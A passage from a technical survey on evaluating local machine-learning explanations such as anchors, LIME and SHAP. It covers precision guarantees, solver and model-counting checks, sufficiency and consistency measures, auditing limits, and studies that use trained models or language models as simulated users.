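6. Repeat with new random splits. Call one method better at a given K only if it has higher coverage at every level of precision, and otherwise say at which levels each method leads.

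## Checking precision by theory and exact computation

An anchor's precision depends on the inputs used to measure it. Researchers can use perturbed inputs, real held-out inputs or every possible combination of feature values. In one experiment on the adult data, anchors had an average precision of about 0.99 on perturbed inputs and about 0.65 over all possible inputs.

### The anchor guarantee

Ribeiro and colleagues designed the anchor method to return a rule A that satisfies

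P( prec(A) ≥ 1 − ε ) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here prec(A) is the rule's precision under the perturbation distribution D, and δ is the chance of accepting a rule below the target precision because of sampling error. δ was set to 0.05, so up to about 50 in every 1,000 anchors could miss the target even under D.

The 2018 beam search works as follows:

1. Start with the empty rule and create candidates by adding one condition that is true of the explained input.
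2. Sample perturbed inputs that satisfy each candidate, run the black-box model on them, and keep the ten candidates that appear most precise.
3. For each of the ten, continue sampling until the confidence interval for its precision lies entirely above or entirely below the target.
4. Store the passing rule with the highest coverage. Extend the ten candidates by another condition and repeat, dropping any candidate that covers no more than the stored rule.

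In step 2, the algorithm uses most of its samples on candidate rules with similar estimated precision. It compares a leading rule with one that could still prove more precise, and stops when their confidence bounds have separated enough. The search always ends, because a rule that lists every feature of the explained input is certain to meet the precision requirement.

The number of samples needed to check a rule depends on the type of confidence bound. The 2016 version used Hoeffding bounds, which are equally wide for all proportions, while the 2018 version uses bounds that are tighter for proportions near 1. If a candidate rule's estimated precision is 0.97 and the target is 0.95, confirming with 95% confidence that this one rule passes takes about 3,700 samples with a Hoeffding bound and about 600 with the newer type. *MAnchors* (2025) speeds up the search by reusing earlier rules but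 keeps the same definition of a valid anchor.

### From perturbed inputs to real ones

For tabular data, D combines the rule's conditions with the rest of a randomly chosen row. Suppose half of all people have professional jobs, but only 10% of those who left school early do. The model predicts "≤ 50K" for 80% of early leavers with professional jobs and for 99% of other early leavers.

Under D, half of the perturbed early leavers have professional jobs, so the education anchor's precision is 0.895, below a target of 0.95. Among real early leavers, its precision is 0.1 × 0.80 + 0.9 × 0.99, or 0.97. The method would add a condition that real users don't need, which would reduce coverage. If professional jobs were more common among early leavers than in the whole population, D would overstate the rule's precision. The guarantee therefore doesn't extend to held-out data.

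### Ten correct predictions out of ten

Real inputs are the right ones to test on, but a narrow rule applies to few of them. Suppose a rule covers 1% of 1,000 test inputs and is right on all ten. A rule with true precision p would achieve this with probability p¹⁰. The standard 95% interval includes every value of p for which that probability is at least 2.5%, so its lower limit is

0.025^(1/10) ≈ 0.69.

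Rules that cover few test inputs often get perfect scores even when their true precision is mediocre. If 100 rules each have a true precision of 0.85 and each cover ten test inputs, about 20 of them will be right on all ten.

A rule needs 72 predictions with no errors, or 110 with one error, for the lower limit to reach 0.95. At 1% coverage, that takes 7,200 or 11,000 test inputs. The average anchor for the recidivism neural network covered only 1.1% of the test set. *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) reports 3,696 distinct rows in the recidivism data. An anchor with 1.1% coverage would apply to about 41 of them, too few to confirm a precision of 0.95 even if every row were available for testing.

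Averages over hundreds of anchors are more reliable, although the anchors share a test set, so their errors aren't independent. The lowest precision in a set, which Li and colleagues used to measure fidelity, is much less reliable because a single narrow rule whose estimated precision is low by chance can determine it.

More data would help, and because precision doesn't depend on true labels, a researcher can use any real input the model can run on.

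### Searching for one counterexample

If the researcher can see inside the model, a solver can check a rule without any test data. Ignatiev and colleagues did this for boosted trees with 50 trees per class and a maximum depth of three. They translated each path through a tree into a logical constraint stating that if an input meets the path's conditions, the tree adds a given amount to the class's score. They then asked a solver whether any input could satisfy the anchor's conditions while another class had the highest score. The solver either returns such an input as a counterexample or proves that none exists, in which case the rule is exact over the whole input space.

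In one illustration, a very small model classifies animals, and the anchor for a pit viper is "no hair, no milk, no teeth and no fins, predict reptile". A toad also meets all four conditions, but the model classifies it as an amphibian. An exact rule for the pit viper needs six conditions, including a tail and no legs.

The researchers checked explanations for every distinct row of five data sets. The last two columns give the share of explanations with at least one counterexample.

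| Data set | Features | Mean conditions per anchor | Anchors | LIME |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult | 12 | 2.8 | 80.5% | 61.3% |
| Loans | 9 | 1.3 | 3.0% | 24.0% |
| Recidivism | 15 | 3.3 | 99.4% | 94.1% |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 11 | 2.2 | 84.4% | 71.9% |
| German credit | 21 | 2.2 | 99.7% | 85.3% |

These results are compatible with a precision of 0.95, because a single error is enough to put an anchor in the table. Suppose an anchor fixes three of the adult data's 12 features and each of the other nine can take four values. The anchor then covers 4⁹, or 262,144, possible inputs. It could be wrong on 13,107 of them and still have a precision of 0.95.

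The anchors for the loan data had few counterexamples, which fits their very high precision in the 2018 experiments. A short rule can be exact on this data because the credit score alone often determines the prediction. Exact rules are longer on other datasets. After Ignatiev and colleagues repaired or shortened the anchors, the rules averaged 4.2 conditions on the adult data, 6.0 on recidivism and 9.0 on German credit.

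The solver ignored LIME's weights and treated its chosen features as a rule, with each feature fixed at its value in the explained input, so the LIME column doesn't measure how well a simulated user would do with LIME. The researchers also set the number of features LIME chose to the length of an explanation they had already proved exact. This probably made LIME's rules longer than the anchors on most of the data sets, so the rules would have fewer counterexamples.

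Some counterexamples are also impossible in practice, such as a person whose recorded sex is female and whose relationship is "husband". *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022) repeated this kind of check with background knowledge about how features relate. Without that knowledge, usually fewer than 20% of explanations were correct for several combinations of method and model. With it, usually more than 60% were correct for anchors and more than 40% for LIME.

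On the recidivism data, Siala and colleagues found very few conflicting pairs of anchors for boosted trees, whereas the solver found a counterexample to almost every anchor in Ignatiev and colleagues' experiment. The two groups trained different models, but the contrast suggests that a set of anchors can be nearly free of conflicts even when almost none of its rules are exact.

### Counting the counterexamples

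A count of the counterexamples gives a precision that can be compared with the target. Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, calculated

precision = (inputs that satisfy the rule and get the same prediction) / (inputs that satisfy the rule),

giving every possible input equal weight. Their black-box models were small binarized neural networks, whose weights and internal signals are all either −1 or 1, which makes them easy to express in logic.

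There are too many inputs to list, so they used the program ApproxMC3 to estimate both counts. As *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (2025) explains, programs of this kind add random constraints that each remove about half the solutions, until few enough remain to count. If n solutions remain after m constraints, the estimate is n · 2^m. The 2025 paper also adds certificates that let a separate program check the result.

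For 300 random test inputs from each data set, the anchor software reported an average precision of about 0.99. Narodytska and colleagues give the average gap between that figure and their own estimate, so each precision below is the reported figure minus the gap. The "nearby inputs" column covers only inputs that differ from the explained one in at most half of the features outside the rule.

| Data set | Reported by the anchor software | All possible inputs | Nearby inputs |
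| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loans | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Adult | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| Recidivism | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.78 |

The formal error bounds on these estimates are loose. At the settings used, they guarantee only an 80% probability that each count is within a factor of 1.8 of the true count. Narodytska and colleagues rely instead on the much smaller errors seen in practice, around 4%. *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (2023) supports this choice, having found that counting and ordinary random sampling gave similar precisions for thresholds up to 0.97.

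The gap more likely comes from the choice of distribution than from the counting. Suppose 95% of people have no capital gains, and the other 5% have low or high gains. A rule that doesn't mention capital gains has a precision of 0.99 for people without any and 0.50 for the rest. Its precision is 0.97 on real people, but it falls to 0.66 if "none", "low" and "high" are weighted equally. The 0.97 is more relevant for predicting the model's output for ordinary people. The 0.66 matters more if the population may change or if someone may deliberately choose unusual inputs.

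In *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees*, Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022) tested this by changing the distribution from which the anchor method samples. Their black-box models were decision trees, for which exact counting is easy. Every input follows exactly one path through a tree, so a program can count the inputs on each path and add them up. In an example with 32 possible inputs, fixing one feature leaves 16, of which 15 get the same prediction, so the precision is exactly 15/16, or about 0.94.

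They built anchors with a target precision of 0.95 twice, once by sampling from the training data and once by sampling every feature value with equal probability. They measured the precision of both sets with all possible inputs weighted equally. The last two columns give the lengths of the uniformly sampled anchors and of rules from their own method, which also had a target of 0.95.

| Data set | Precision: training data | Precision: uniform sampling | Conditions: uniform anchors | Conditions: own method |
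| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult | 0.77 | 0.94 | 10.0 | 6.3 |
| Dermatology | 0.33 | 0.87 | 13.1 | 4.1 |
| Chess endgames | 0.69 | 0.97 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Letters | 0.71 | 0.66 | 13.7 | 8.0 |
| Soybean | 0.34 | 0.75 | 19.2 | 6.4 |
| Spam | 0.63 | 0.65 | 28.0 | 3.8 |
| Texture | 0.32 | 0.32 | 17.5 | 5.4 |

Precision rose sharply on four data sets, which suggests that the mismatch between distributions caused much of the shortfall there. It fell or barely changed on the other three, so the shortfall must also have another cause. Izza and colleagues observed that the anchor software can generate samples outside the distribution it was given, which may be part of the reason.

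Their own method averaged a precision of at least 0.96 on every data set, and it usually needed fewer conditions. The method starts with all the features on the path of the input being explained and removes them one at a time, as long as the exact precision stays above the target. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) applies the same procedure to naive Bayes classifiers, which add up a separate score for each feature. In one example with a target of 0.85, the starting rule uses features 1, 2 and 5 and has a precision of 1. Removing feature 1 would lower precision to 0.75, so it stays. Removing feature 2 gives 0.875, which is above the target. Removing feature 5 as well would give 0.56, so the final rule uses features 1 and 5.

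This procedure can miss a shorter rule, because removing a condition sometimes raises precision. But at least 96% of the rules for decision trees contained no smaller rule that also met the target. The method needs access to the model's structure, so it can't replace anchors when the model is a black box.

### Sufficiency and consistency

The exact methods give every possible input equal weight, whereas a simulated user's precision depends on which inputs actually occur. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, define two measures relative to the data distribution. For inputs x and x′ drawn from that distribution,

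sufficiency = average over x of P( f(x′) = f(x) | the explanation of x applies to x′ )

consistency = average over x of P( f(x′) = f(x) | x′ receives the same explanation as x ).

If a system explains a prediction of "savannah" by pointing to a zebra in the picture, sufficiency depends on all pictures with zebras, while consistency depends only on those that the system explains by pointing to the zebra. A zebra picture that the system explains by pointing to a baobab tree counts toward sufficiency but not consistency.

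For anchors, sufficiency equals the average precision on real inputs. Dasgupta and colleagues show that consistency can differ from sufficiency. On the adult data, one anchor was the explanation for 2,364 test inputs, and the model predicted "≤ 50K" for all of them, so its consistency was 1.00. But the rule applied to 7,438 inputs, and the model made that prediction for only 7,049 of them, so its sufficiency was 0.95.

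This anchor had a target precision of only 0.5. Raising the target to 0.95 for the same person produced a longer rule with a sufficiency of 0.98, but it covered 1,690 inputs instead of 7,438. The shorter rule was already about precise enough on real data, so with the stricter target this user lost more than three quarters of the coverage for a gain of three percentage points.

A simulated user needs sufficiency, because using consistency would require knowing the new input's explanation, which can't be produced without running the model on that input. SHAP, which divides a prediction among the features, has perfect consistency. Its feature scores add up to the prediction minus a constant, so two inputs with identical scores must get the same prediction. But this doesn't help anyone predict the output for an input that has no scores yet.

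Both measures can be estimated from a sample of n inputs. For sufficiency, the estimator takes each input's explanation, finds the other sampled inputs to which it applies, and calculates the share with the same prediction. It then averages these shares, counting an explanation that applies to no other input as zero. The mean squared error is at most

4/n + ( Σ p(π) · e^(−(n−1)q(π)) )²,

where p(π) is the share of inputs that receive explanation π and q(π) is its coverage.

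With 1,000 inputs and explanations that each cover 1%, the second term is negligible and the typical error is at most about 0.06. A sample far too small to verify any single explanation can therefore give a fair estimate of their average precision. If each explanation covers only 0.1%, about 37% will apply to no other input in the sample, and the estimate could be too low by as much as 0.37.

This bias makes some published scores hard to interpret. In a test on movie reviews with samples of 1,000, anchors had an estimated sufficiency of 0.61. Highlighting every word in a review scored 0 because no two reviews were the same, although its true sufficiency is 1. About 44% of the anchors also applied to no other review, so the anchors' true sufficiency was probably well above 0.61. Dropping such explanations would avoid the automatic zeros, but the result would describe only the broader explanations.

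### Auditing explanations that cover little

An average can be good even when a minority of explanations are very bad. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) considers an auditor who wants to know what share of explanations have an error rate above some limit. The auditor sees a random sample of inputs with the model's outputs and explanations, but can't query the model on other inputs. Loan applicants who pool the decisions they received would be in this position.

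They prove that the amount of data needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ, where λ is the coverage of the narrowest explanation. Some growth is unavoidable because the auditor can judge an explanation only from inputs it applies to. To estimate a 5% error rate with a standard error of one percentage point, an auditor needs about 475 covered inputs. That takes 9,500 inputs in total at 5% coverage and 47,500 at 1%. Pooling information across explanations can't remove the problem in general, because the proof constructs models and rules for which an auditor with only a few inputs per region learns nothing about the share of bad explanations.

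Linear explanations can be much narrower than this in high dimensions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg describe data on three concentric spheres, where the model assigns the middle sphere to one class and the inner and outer spheres to the other. For any point on the outer sphere, a linear explanation that applies within a fixed distance of the point either has an error rate of at least 1/6 or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the data, where d is the number of dimensions. In 20 dimensions, this coverage limit is less than one input in a billion.

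They consider anchors auditable on tables with few features but not on images, where a rule may cover almost no realistic picture. Unlike the auditor they describe, a researcher running a simulated user can run the model on any input. But to measure precision on real data, the researcher still needs enough real inputs that satisfy each rule.

### Precise rules that are provably short

The anchor guarantee limits how imprecise a rule can be, but it doesn't limit the rule's length. In *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations*, Blanc, Lange and Tan (2021) point out that a greedy search can return a rule with nearly all the features even when two would be enough.

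Suppose, for example, that a model has 30 yes-or-no features and predicts "yes" when exactly one of the first two is true. Fixing either of these features alone leaves the prediction at 50–50, just as fixing an irrelevant feature does. A greedy search that adds the most precise condition at each step can then only choose at random, and it needs about ten conditions on average before it includes one of the two relevant features. It adds the other one next, so the rule has about 11 conditions instead of two. Beam search would often do better here because it keeps several candidate rules at each step.

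Blanc and colleagues instead choose features by *noise stability*, which measures how often a prediction stays the same under small random changes to the input. In the example, fixing one of the relevant features leaves the prediction dependent on one feature instead of two, so it changes less often. Fixing an irrelevant feature does not make the prediction more stable. The algorithm in effect follows one path through a decision tree that approximates the model, without building the rest of the tree, which might be far too large.

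They prove that for most inputs, the algorithm finds a rule that meets the precision target and whose length doesn't depend on the total number of features. The length depends on the precision target, the share of inputs on which the algorithm may fail, and the average number of features needed to fully determine the model's prediction. The algorithm only needs to query the model, and its running time grows polynomially with these quantities and the number of features.

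The phrase "for most inputs" is essential because earlier work had shown that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can find, for every model and input, a sufficiently precise rule whose length is close to the shortest possible. Blanc and colleagues avoid this limit by allowing some failures and by comparing length with the model's average complexity instead of the shortest rule for each input.

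The theorem also assumes that features are yes-or-no, independent, and equally likely to take either value. A short rule with a proven precision of 0.95 under that assumption could have a different precision on real people, so a researcher would need to test it on held-out data, as with an anchor.

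## Trained models and language models as simulated users

To test LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues had to write rules by hand, such as lime-n and lime-t, for when the simulated user should rely on an explanation. Later researchers replaced these rules with a model that learns how to use explanations from examples paired with the correct answers. The same procedure works for explanations in the form of weights, rules, highlighted words or plain English, and researchers don't have to decide where a linear explanation applies.

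The drawback of using a trained model or language model as the simulated user is that the score depends on the learner as well as the explanation. A fixed rule has no information about the black-box model except the explanation, so every correct prediction comes from the explanation. A trained model can also find patterns in the inputs, and a language model has already learned much about jobs, films and emotions. Either may predict the black-box output without using the explanation, so researchers also need to test the same learner with no explanation.

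### Training a model on what a user would see

Chen and colleagues call their method SimEvals, short for simulated evaluations. It has four steps:

1. Choose a task and define the correct answer to each question.
2. Collect what a participant in a human study would see for each question, such as an input and its explanation.
3. Train a model, the *agent*, to give the correct answer from this information. Each explanation method gets its own agent.
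4. Measure each agent's accuracy on new questions, and take the most promising explanation methods forward to a human study.

In one task, the agent predicts the black-box model's output for a row of tabular data. The table shows the agent's accuracy in percent after different amounts of training.

| Shown with the input | 16 training examples | 32 | 100 | 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LIME | 94.2 | 99.8 | 100 | 100 |
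| Anchor | 89.2 | 93.5 | 94.7 | 93.7 |
| No explanation | 82.3 | 83.7 | 85.7 | 88.7 |

The ranking matches that of Hase and Bansal's human study, but it isn't comparable with Ribeiro and colleagues' results. Ribeiro and colleagues' simulated user applies an explanation of one input to other inputs, while this agent sees an explanation of the same input whose output it has to predict. Adding up the LIME weights for that input nearly gives the answer, so the perfect score may show little more than that the agent learned to add these weights.

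Anchors add 9.8 percentage points over no explanation after 32 training examples but only 5.0 after 1,000, largely because the agent without explanations gradually learns to imitate the black-box model from the inputs alone.

Training can also hide a defect that would mislead a person. If a software error reversed the sign of every LIME weight, an agent trained on the reversed weights would learn to correct for this and score just as well. Chen and colleagues therefore use the agent's accuracy to measure how much useful information an explanation contains, not to predict human accuracy. They also warn that small differences between agents may not carry over to people.

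In a second task, the agent had to predict whether a model's output would rise if one feature increased. The researchers trained a different model for each of the 10,000 questions so that the agent couldn't memorize any single model's behavior. After only four training examples, the agent with LIME was right 92.9% of the time. The agent with SHAP was right 56.3% of the time, little better than the 52.1% without explanations. A positive SHAP score means that a feature's current value raised the prediction, but a higher value wouldn't necessarily raise it further.

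SHAP did much better in a third task, detecting whether someone had filled in missing ages with the average age before training the model. The researchers varied the number of explained inputs that the agent saw for each question. With SHAP, accuracy rose from 63.2% with one input to 84% with ten and 99.8% with 100. With LIME, it reached only 75.9% with 1,000. Varying this number is the closest SimEvals comes to raising K, although the agent answers one question about the whole model instead of predicting its outputs.

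### Simulated and real fraud analysts

*A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (Martin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared simulated users with professionals who review online purchases for fraud. In an earlier study, these analysts had seen each transaction with a fraud model's score, either alone or with an explanation from LIME, TreeSHAP or TreeInterpreter. Each explanation listed six of the 112 features. The simulated users were random forests trained on the same kinds of information from 1,000 transactions and tested on 500.

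They measured the share of possible revenue lost through wrong decisions, so lower is better.

| Shown with the transaction | Fraud model alone | Simulated analyst | Real analysts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 0.102 | 0.071 | 0.100 |
| Score and LIME | 0.164 | 0.103 | 0.116 |
| Score and TreeSHAP | 0.109 | 0.081 | 0.097 |
| Score only | 0.133 | 0.097 | 0.092 |

The first column varies because each row uses different test transactions. Neither the simulated nor the real analysts did significantly better with any explanation than with the score alone. The researchers count this as initial evidence for running simulations first. This evidence is weak because a simulation too noisy to detect any difference would have matched the human study just as well. For LIME, the simulated analyst's 90% interval ran from 0.061 to 0.131.

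Martin and colleagues also checked whether their agents were just copying the fraud model's score. The agents with explanations lost less revenue than the fraud model, so they must have used something besides the score. But the agent with no explanation also lost less than the fraud model, which suggests that much of the improvement came from the transaction data.

Agreement on individual transactions was modest. The researchers used the simulated analyst's output to predict whether the real analyst would call a transaction fraudulent, and scored the predictions by the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The simulated analysts scored between 0.68 and 0.73. The fraud model's own score did about as well, at 0.70 to 0.73, so training a simulated analyst added little.

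In another simulation, the agents saw the score and explanation without the transaction. Losses barely changed with TreeInterpreter (0.072 against 0.071) but rose from 0.103 to 0.152 with LIME. Analysts might therefore save time by reading only a TreeInterpreter explanation, though this would need testing with people. In all these experiments, the correct answer was whether the transaction was really fraudulent, not what the fraud model predicted, so the results don't measure precision.

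### Explanations in plain language

In *MaNtLE*, Menon, Zaman and Srivastava (2023) trained a language model to write the explanations, using about 200,000 artificial classification tasks with known rules. Given around ten inputs and a classifier's predictions for them, the model writes a sentence such as "If Education not equal to Dropout, then Income is certainly >50K". A program then translates the sentence into a logical condition and applies it, so the simulated user is still a fixed rule.

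The researchers compared MaNtLE with LIME and anchors on three data sets and four kinds of classifier, allowing each method at most 15 calls to the classifier. On the inputs used to write the explanation, the best version of MaNtLE agreed with the classifier 11% more often than anchors and 37% more often than LIME, in relative terms. On new inputs, anchors did better than MaNtLE in eight of the twelve cases and averaged 60% agreement, compared with 55% for MaNtLE. MaNtLE's lead on the original inputs probably comes partly from its selection step, which generates several candidate sentences and keeps the one that best fits those inputs.

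The limit of 15 calls severely handicapped LIME, which could make only one perturbed copy of each input and agreed with the classifiers about half the time. Menon and colleagues chose the limit because calls to large commercial models cost money. The result is little evidence of how LIME performs with its usual 5,000 copies.

An agreement rate doesn't show whether an explanation was wrong about an input or didn't apply to it. In another experiment on the adult data, Menon and colleagues therefore measured precision and coverage while raising the number of examples from 10 to 1,000. To use the extra examples, the program writes explanations from eight groups of ten examples and keeps the one that best fits all the examples. Precision rose with the number of examples. This experiment varies how much evidence goes into an explanation, while K stays at one.

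### Nearest neighbors as a simulated user

*Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score called AXE, which also amounts to a simulated user. AXE takes the n most important features in an explanation, finds the k inputs most similar to the explained one on those features alone, and predicts the black box's output from its outputs for those neighbors. An explanation scores well if its features separate inputs that get different predictions.

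For one diabetes prediction, with n = 4 and k = 5, SHAP's features scored 1.0 and LIME's scored 0.6. The program uses the weights only to choose the features, so two explanations with the same top four features get the same score even if they show every effect in opposite directions.

Like the SimEvals agent, this simulated user predicts the output for the same input that the explanation describes. The published algorithm doesn't remove that input from the data, so it can count as its own nearest neighbor, which inflates the score when k is small. Removing the input would make the test fairer.

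Using only real inputs helps when someone is trying to deceive the explanation method. Rawal and colleagues tested models that decided by sex or race but had been altered to make LIME or SHAP point to a harmless feature. In all ten cases, AXE gave a higher average score to explanations that named the protected feature. Two measures that rely on perturbed inputs failed half their checks, probably because the altered models behave differently on unrealistic inputs.

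### Language models that imitate a classifier

A language model can use an explanation without training for the task. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested this with *concept-based explanations*, which describe patterns inside a text classifier by listing related words. For example, a concept described by "attorney", "lawyers" and "counsel" might count towards the class "attorney". Finding these concepts requires access to the classifier's internals, so the classifier isn't a black box in this experiment.

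The simulator's prompt first describes the task, sometimes with explanations of the classifier as a whole. It may then include 20 texts with the classifier's outputs and, in some prompts, an explanation of each output. The simulator then predicts the classifier's outputs for 20 new texts, which come without explanations because those could give away the answers. The classifier is right on half of the 40 texts, so a simulator that just classifies the texts correctly should score about 0.5.

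Poché and colleagues ran more than 24,000 settings with GPT-4o-mini for about $7, and a smaller set with two Gemini models. The same method of finding concepts scored best with all three simulators, and two methods scored at or near the bottom, about the same as or worse than no explanation. But when the prompt included the real class names, explanations made no detectable difference to GPT-4o-mini's overall scores. The researchers suspected that it was classifying the texts itself. When they replaced names such as "surgeon" with "Class_0", explanations clearly helped. Explanations of individual outputs gave no further improvement once the simulator had explanations of the whole classifier.

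### High scores without explanations

In September 2026, Poché and colleagues published a replication with newer simulators and more data. They also added two kinds of local explanation: *feature attributions*, which score each word's contribution to an output, and *rationales*, which are written justifications. The prompts differed as follows.

| Prompt | Explains the whole classifier | Shows 20 texts with outputs | Explains those outputs |
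| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Class names only | no | no | no |
| Examples only | no | yes | no |
| Concepts, short | yes | no | no |
| Concepts with examples | yes | yes | no |
| Concepts, full | yes | yes | yes |
| Attributions or rationales | no | yes | yes |

Simulators given only the task description and class names scored above 0.7 on several data sets. Since the classifier gets half the texts wrong, a score of 0.7 requires the simulator to match at least 40% of the classifier's errors. Some of these are probably errors any reader might make on ambiguous or mislabeled texts.

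On film reviews, the simulators' answers had little to do with the output of the classifier they were supposed to imitate, matching it only 45–53% of the time across all the prompts. When the prompt gave only the class names, the simulators matched the true sentiment more than 90% of the time.

Explanations changed the scores very little. For three of the four simulators (Qwen-3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B and Phi-4), average scores were around 0.64–0.68, and concepts added about one to three percentage points. Attributions helped significantly only with Qwen, and rationales didn't reliably help any of the three. With the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, every kind of explanation lowered the score. LIME ranked first among ten attribution methods, but it led each of the others by at most 0.004 on average, and none of the 45 pairwise comparisons was significant.

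Poché and colleagues propose that the simulators rely mostly on prior knowledge of the task. Different prompts produced the same answer 77–90% of the time. In one test with the classes dentist, physician and surgeon, one method gave a useful concept for "dentist", with words such as "dentistry" and "teeth", while another listed "scholarship" and "professor". Both methods scored 0.712. Explicitly telling the simulator to imitate a classifier, even when its own answer would differ, generally made the scores worse.

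The explanations may have contained little new information, so these results don't prove that the simulators ignored them. Explanations helped most on texts with easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where direct classification is harder. The study also used only small simulators, with at most 15 billion parameters and no step-by-step reasoning. A larger model might follow the explanations better, but it would also classify the texts better without them.

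### Naming the class as an explanation

Hiding the class names stops the simulator from answering directly, but an explanation can help just by revealing those names. Poché and colleagues tested a baseline whose "concepts" are only the class names, so the explanation for the output "Class_0" might be "surgeon". The simulator can then classify new texts as it would if the names were visible, and convert its answers to the anonymous labels.

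When the class names were hidden, this baseline beat every other concept method, with an average lead of 0.022 over the best real method and 0.138 over no explanation. With the real names visible, it was only 0.002 better than no explanation, which wasn't significant. Explanations can therefore score highest when names are hidden by revealing what the labels stand for, even if they contain no information about how the classifier decides. Hiding class names inside the explanations wouldn't prevent this, since words like "scalpel" would still reveal what the labels stand for.

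The replication ends with these recommendations:

- Include extra texts that the classifier gets wrong, to focus the test on its own behavior.
- Include a baseline that merely reveals the labels.
- Use several simulators, preferably capable ones, and report each one's results.
- Repeat the test with enough random samples, and report the size of each effect as well as its significance.
- Choose new or difficult tasks that the simulator can't easily solve from what it already knows.

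The first recommendation makes methods easier to tell apart, but the score no longer estimates precision on ordinary inputs. Suppose a simulator matches 90% of a classifier's correct outputs and 40% of its errors. It scores 65% on a sample split evenly between correct outputs and errors. If the classifier is right on 90% of ordinary inputs, the simulator would match 85% of its outputs on them. Researchers could report both figures.

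### Highlighted evidence and written reasoning

Hong and Roth (2026) found much larger gains in a different task in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*. Three language models answered questions about short passages. A simulator, GPT-5-mini, was given a model's answer to one question and predicted that model's answer to another question about the same passage, with and without an explanation of the first answer. The table gives the percentage-point gain in exact matches across 1,204 pairs of questions.

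| Explanation of the first answer | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most influential sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Most influential word or phrase | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Influential text, reworded by a language model | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Justification written after answering | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Step-by-step reasoning before answering | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

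The first three rows use feature attributions and the last two use self-generated rationales. Results differ more within each group than between the two groups. Hong and Roth also varied the amount of evidence and found that showing the three most influential sentences instead of one raised the average gain from 13.8 to 16.9 points, while showing more words or phrases helped very little.

Step-by-step reasoning produced the largest gains, but most of its benefit wasn't specific to the model being explained. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of Llama's own answers by 24.0 points and predictions of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2 points, about three quarters as much. The reasoning probably helped the simulator understand the passage, and perhaps recognize questions that couldn't be answered from it.

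The choice of learner also affected the comparison. Hong and Roth trained a smaller model to imitate each question-answering model, with and without its explanations. The smaller model's gains from explanations agreed fairly well with GPT-5-mini's for step-by-step reasoning, but the agreement was weak or negative for attributions inserted into fixed sentences. The large gain from influential sentences may therefore depend on a simulator that reads them in the prompt.

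### Letting the simulator abstain

Of these designs, only MaNtLE's allows the simulated user to make no prediction, so it is the only one that measures coverage.

| Design | Can the simulator abstain? | What the researchers varied |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SimEvals | no | training examples; explained inputs per question |
| Fraud case study | no | whether the agent saw the transaction |
| MaNtLE | yes, where the rule doesn't apply | examples used to write the explanation |
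| AXE | no | features taken from the explanation |
| ConSim and its replication | no | presence of examples and explanations |
| Hong and Roth | no | sentences or words in the explanation |

The ConSim replication left out answers that the program couldn't read, but these were formatting failures rather than abstentions, and they made up less than 1% of the total. In Hong and Roth's experiment, the simulator could answer "NA" to predict that the question-answering model would decline to answer, so this wasn't an abstention by the simulator either.

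None of these studies produced a curve of coverage against K, but the trained simulators could be adapted to produce one. A SimEvals agent can give a probability with each prediction, and AXE can report how many neighbors agree. Researchers could accept only predictions whose probability or agreement is above a threshold, and vary that threshold, as Ribeiro and colleagues did for LIME. They could also let a language model answer "cannot tell", much as Chen, Zhong and colleagues' notation allows for "cannot infer".

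Coverage would then have a different meaning. An anchor's coverage depends only on its conditions, while a learner may be confident about an input that the explanation doesn't apply to. Coverage would therefore also have to be measured without explanations. Suppose a language model can predict 60% of a classifier's outputs with a precision of 0.95 without explanations, and 70% at the same precision with five. The five explanations have added ten percentage points of coverage.

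## Whether people behave like the simulated user

Unlike a simulated user, people sometimes add up weights wrongly, forget a rule or guess when they should abstain. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore also tested LIME and anchors on 26 students in 2018, using versions of precision and coverage adapted for human participants.

### The 2018 study

The students had all taken a machine-learning course or were taking one. For the adult and recidivism data, the study had four steps:

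1. The student looked through ten of the model's predictions without explanations, then predicted its output for ten random test inputs.
2. The student saw one explanation and predicted the output for ten test inputs.
3. The student saw two explanations and again made predictions for ten test inputs.
4. The student repeated the procedure on the other data set with the other explanation method.

The researchers asked the students to predict only when they were very confident and to choose "I don't know" otherwise. They call the resulting coverage *perceived* because it depends on where students thought they could predict, not on where the explanation applied.

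The students also predicted the answers of a system that answers multiple-choice questions about pictures. Each student saw a LIME explanation for one picture and an anchor for the other, and predicted answers to 20 questions before and after seeing the explanation.

The table gives precision and coverage in percent, and the average time per prediction in seconds.

| Task | Explanations | Precision: LIME | Precision: anchors | Coverage: LIME | Coverage: anchors | Time: LIME | Time: anchors |
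| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult | 1 | 68.3 | 100.0 | 89.2 | 43.1 | 28.5 | 13.0 |
| Adult | 2 | 89.9 | 87.4 | 78.5 | 62.3 | 37.8 | 10.5 |
| Recidivism | 1 | 98.1 | 97.8 | 55.4 | 24.6 | 24.6 | 14.4 |
| Recidivism | 2 | 72.9 | 95.8 | 63.1 | 45.4 | 24.4 | 19.2 |
| First picture | 1 | 57.5 | 93.0 | 71.5 | 31.9 | 8.6 | 5.4 |
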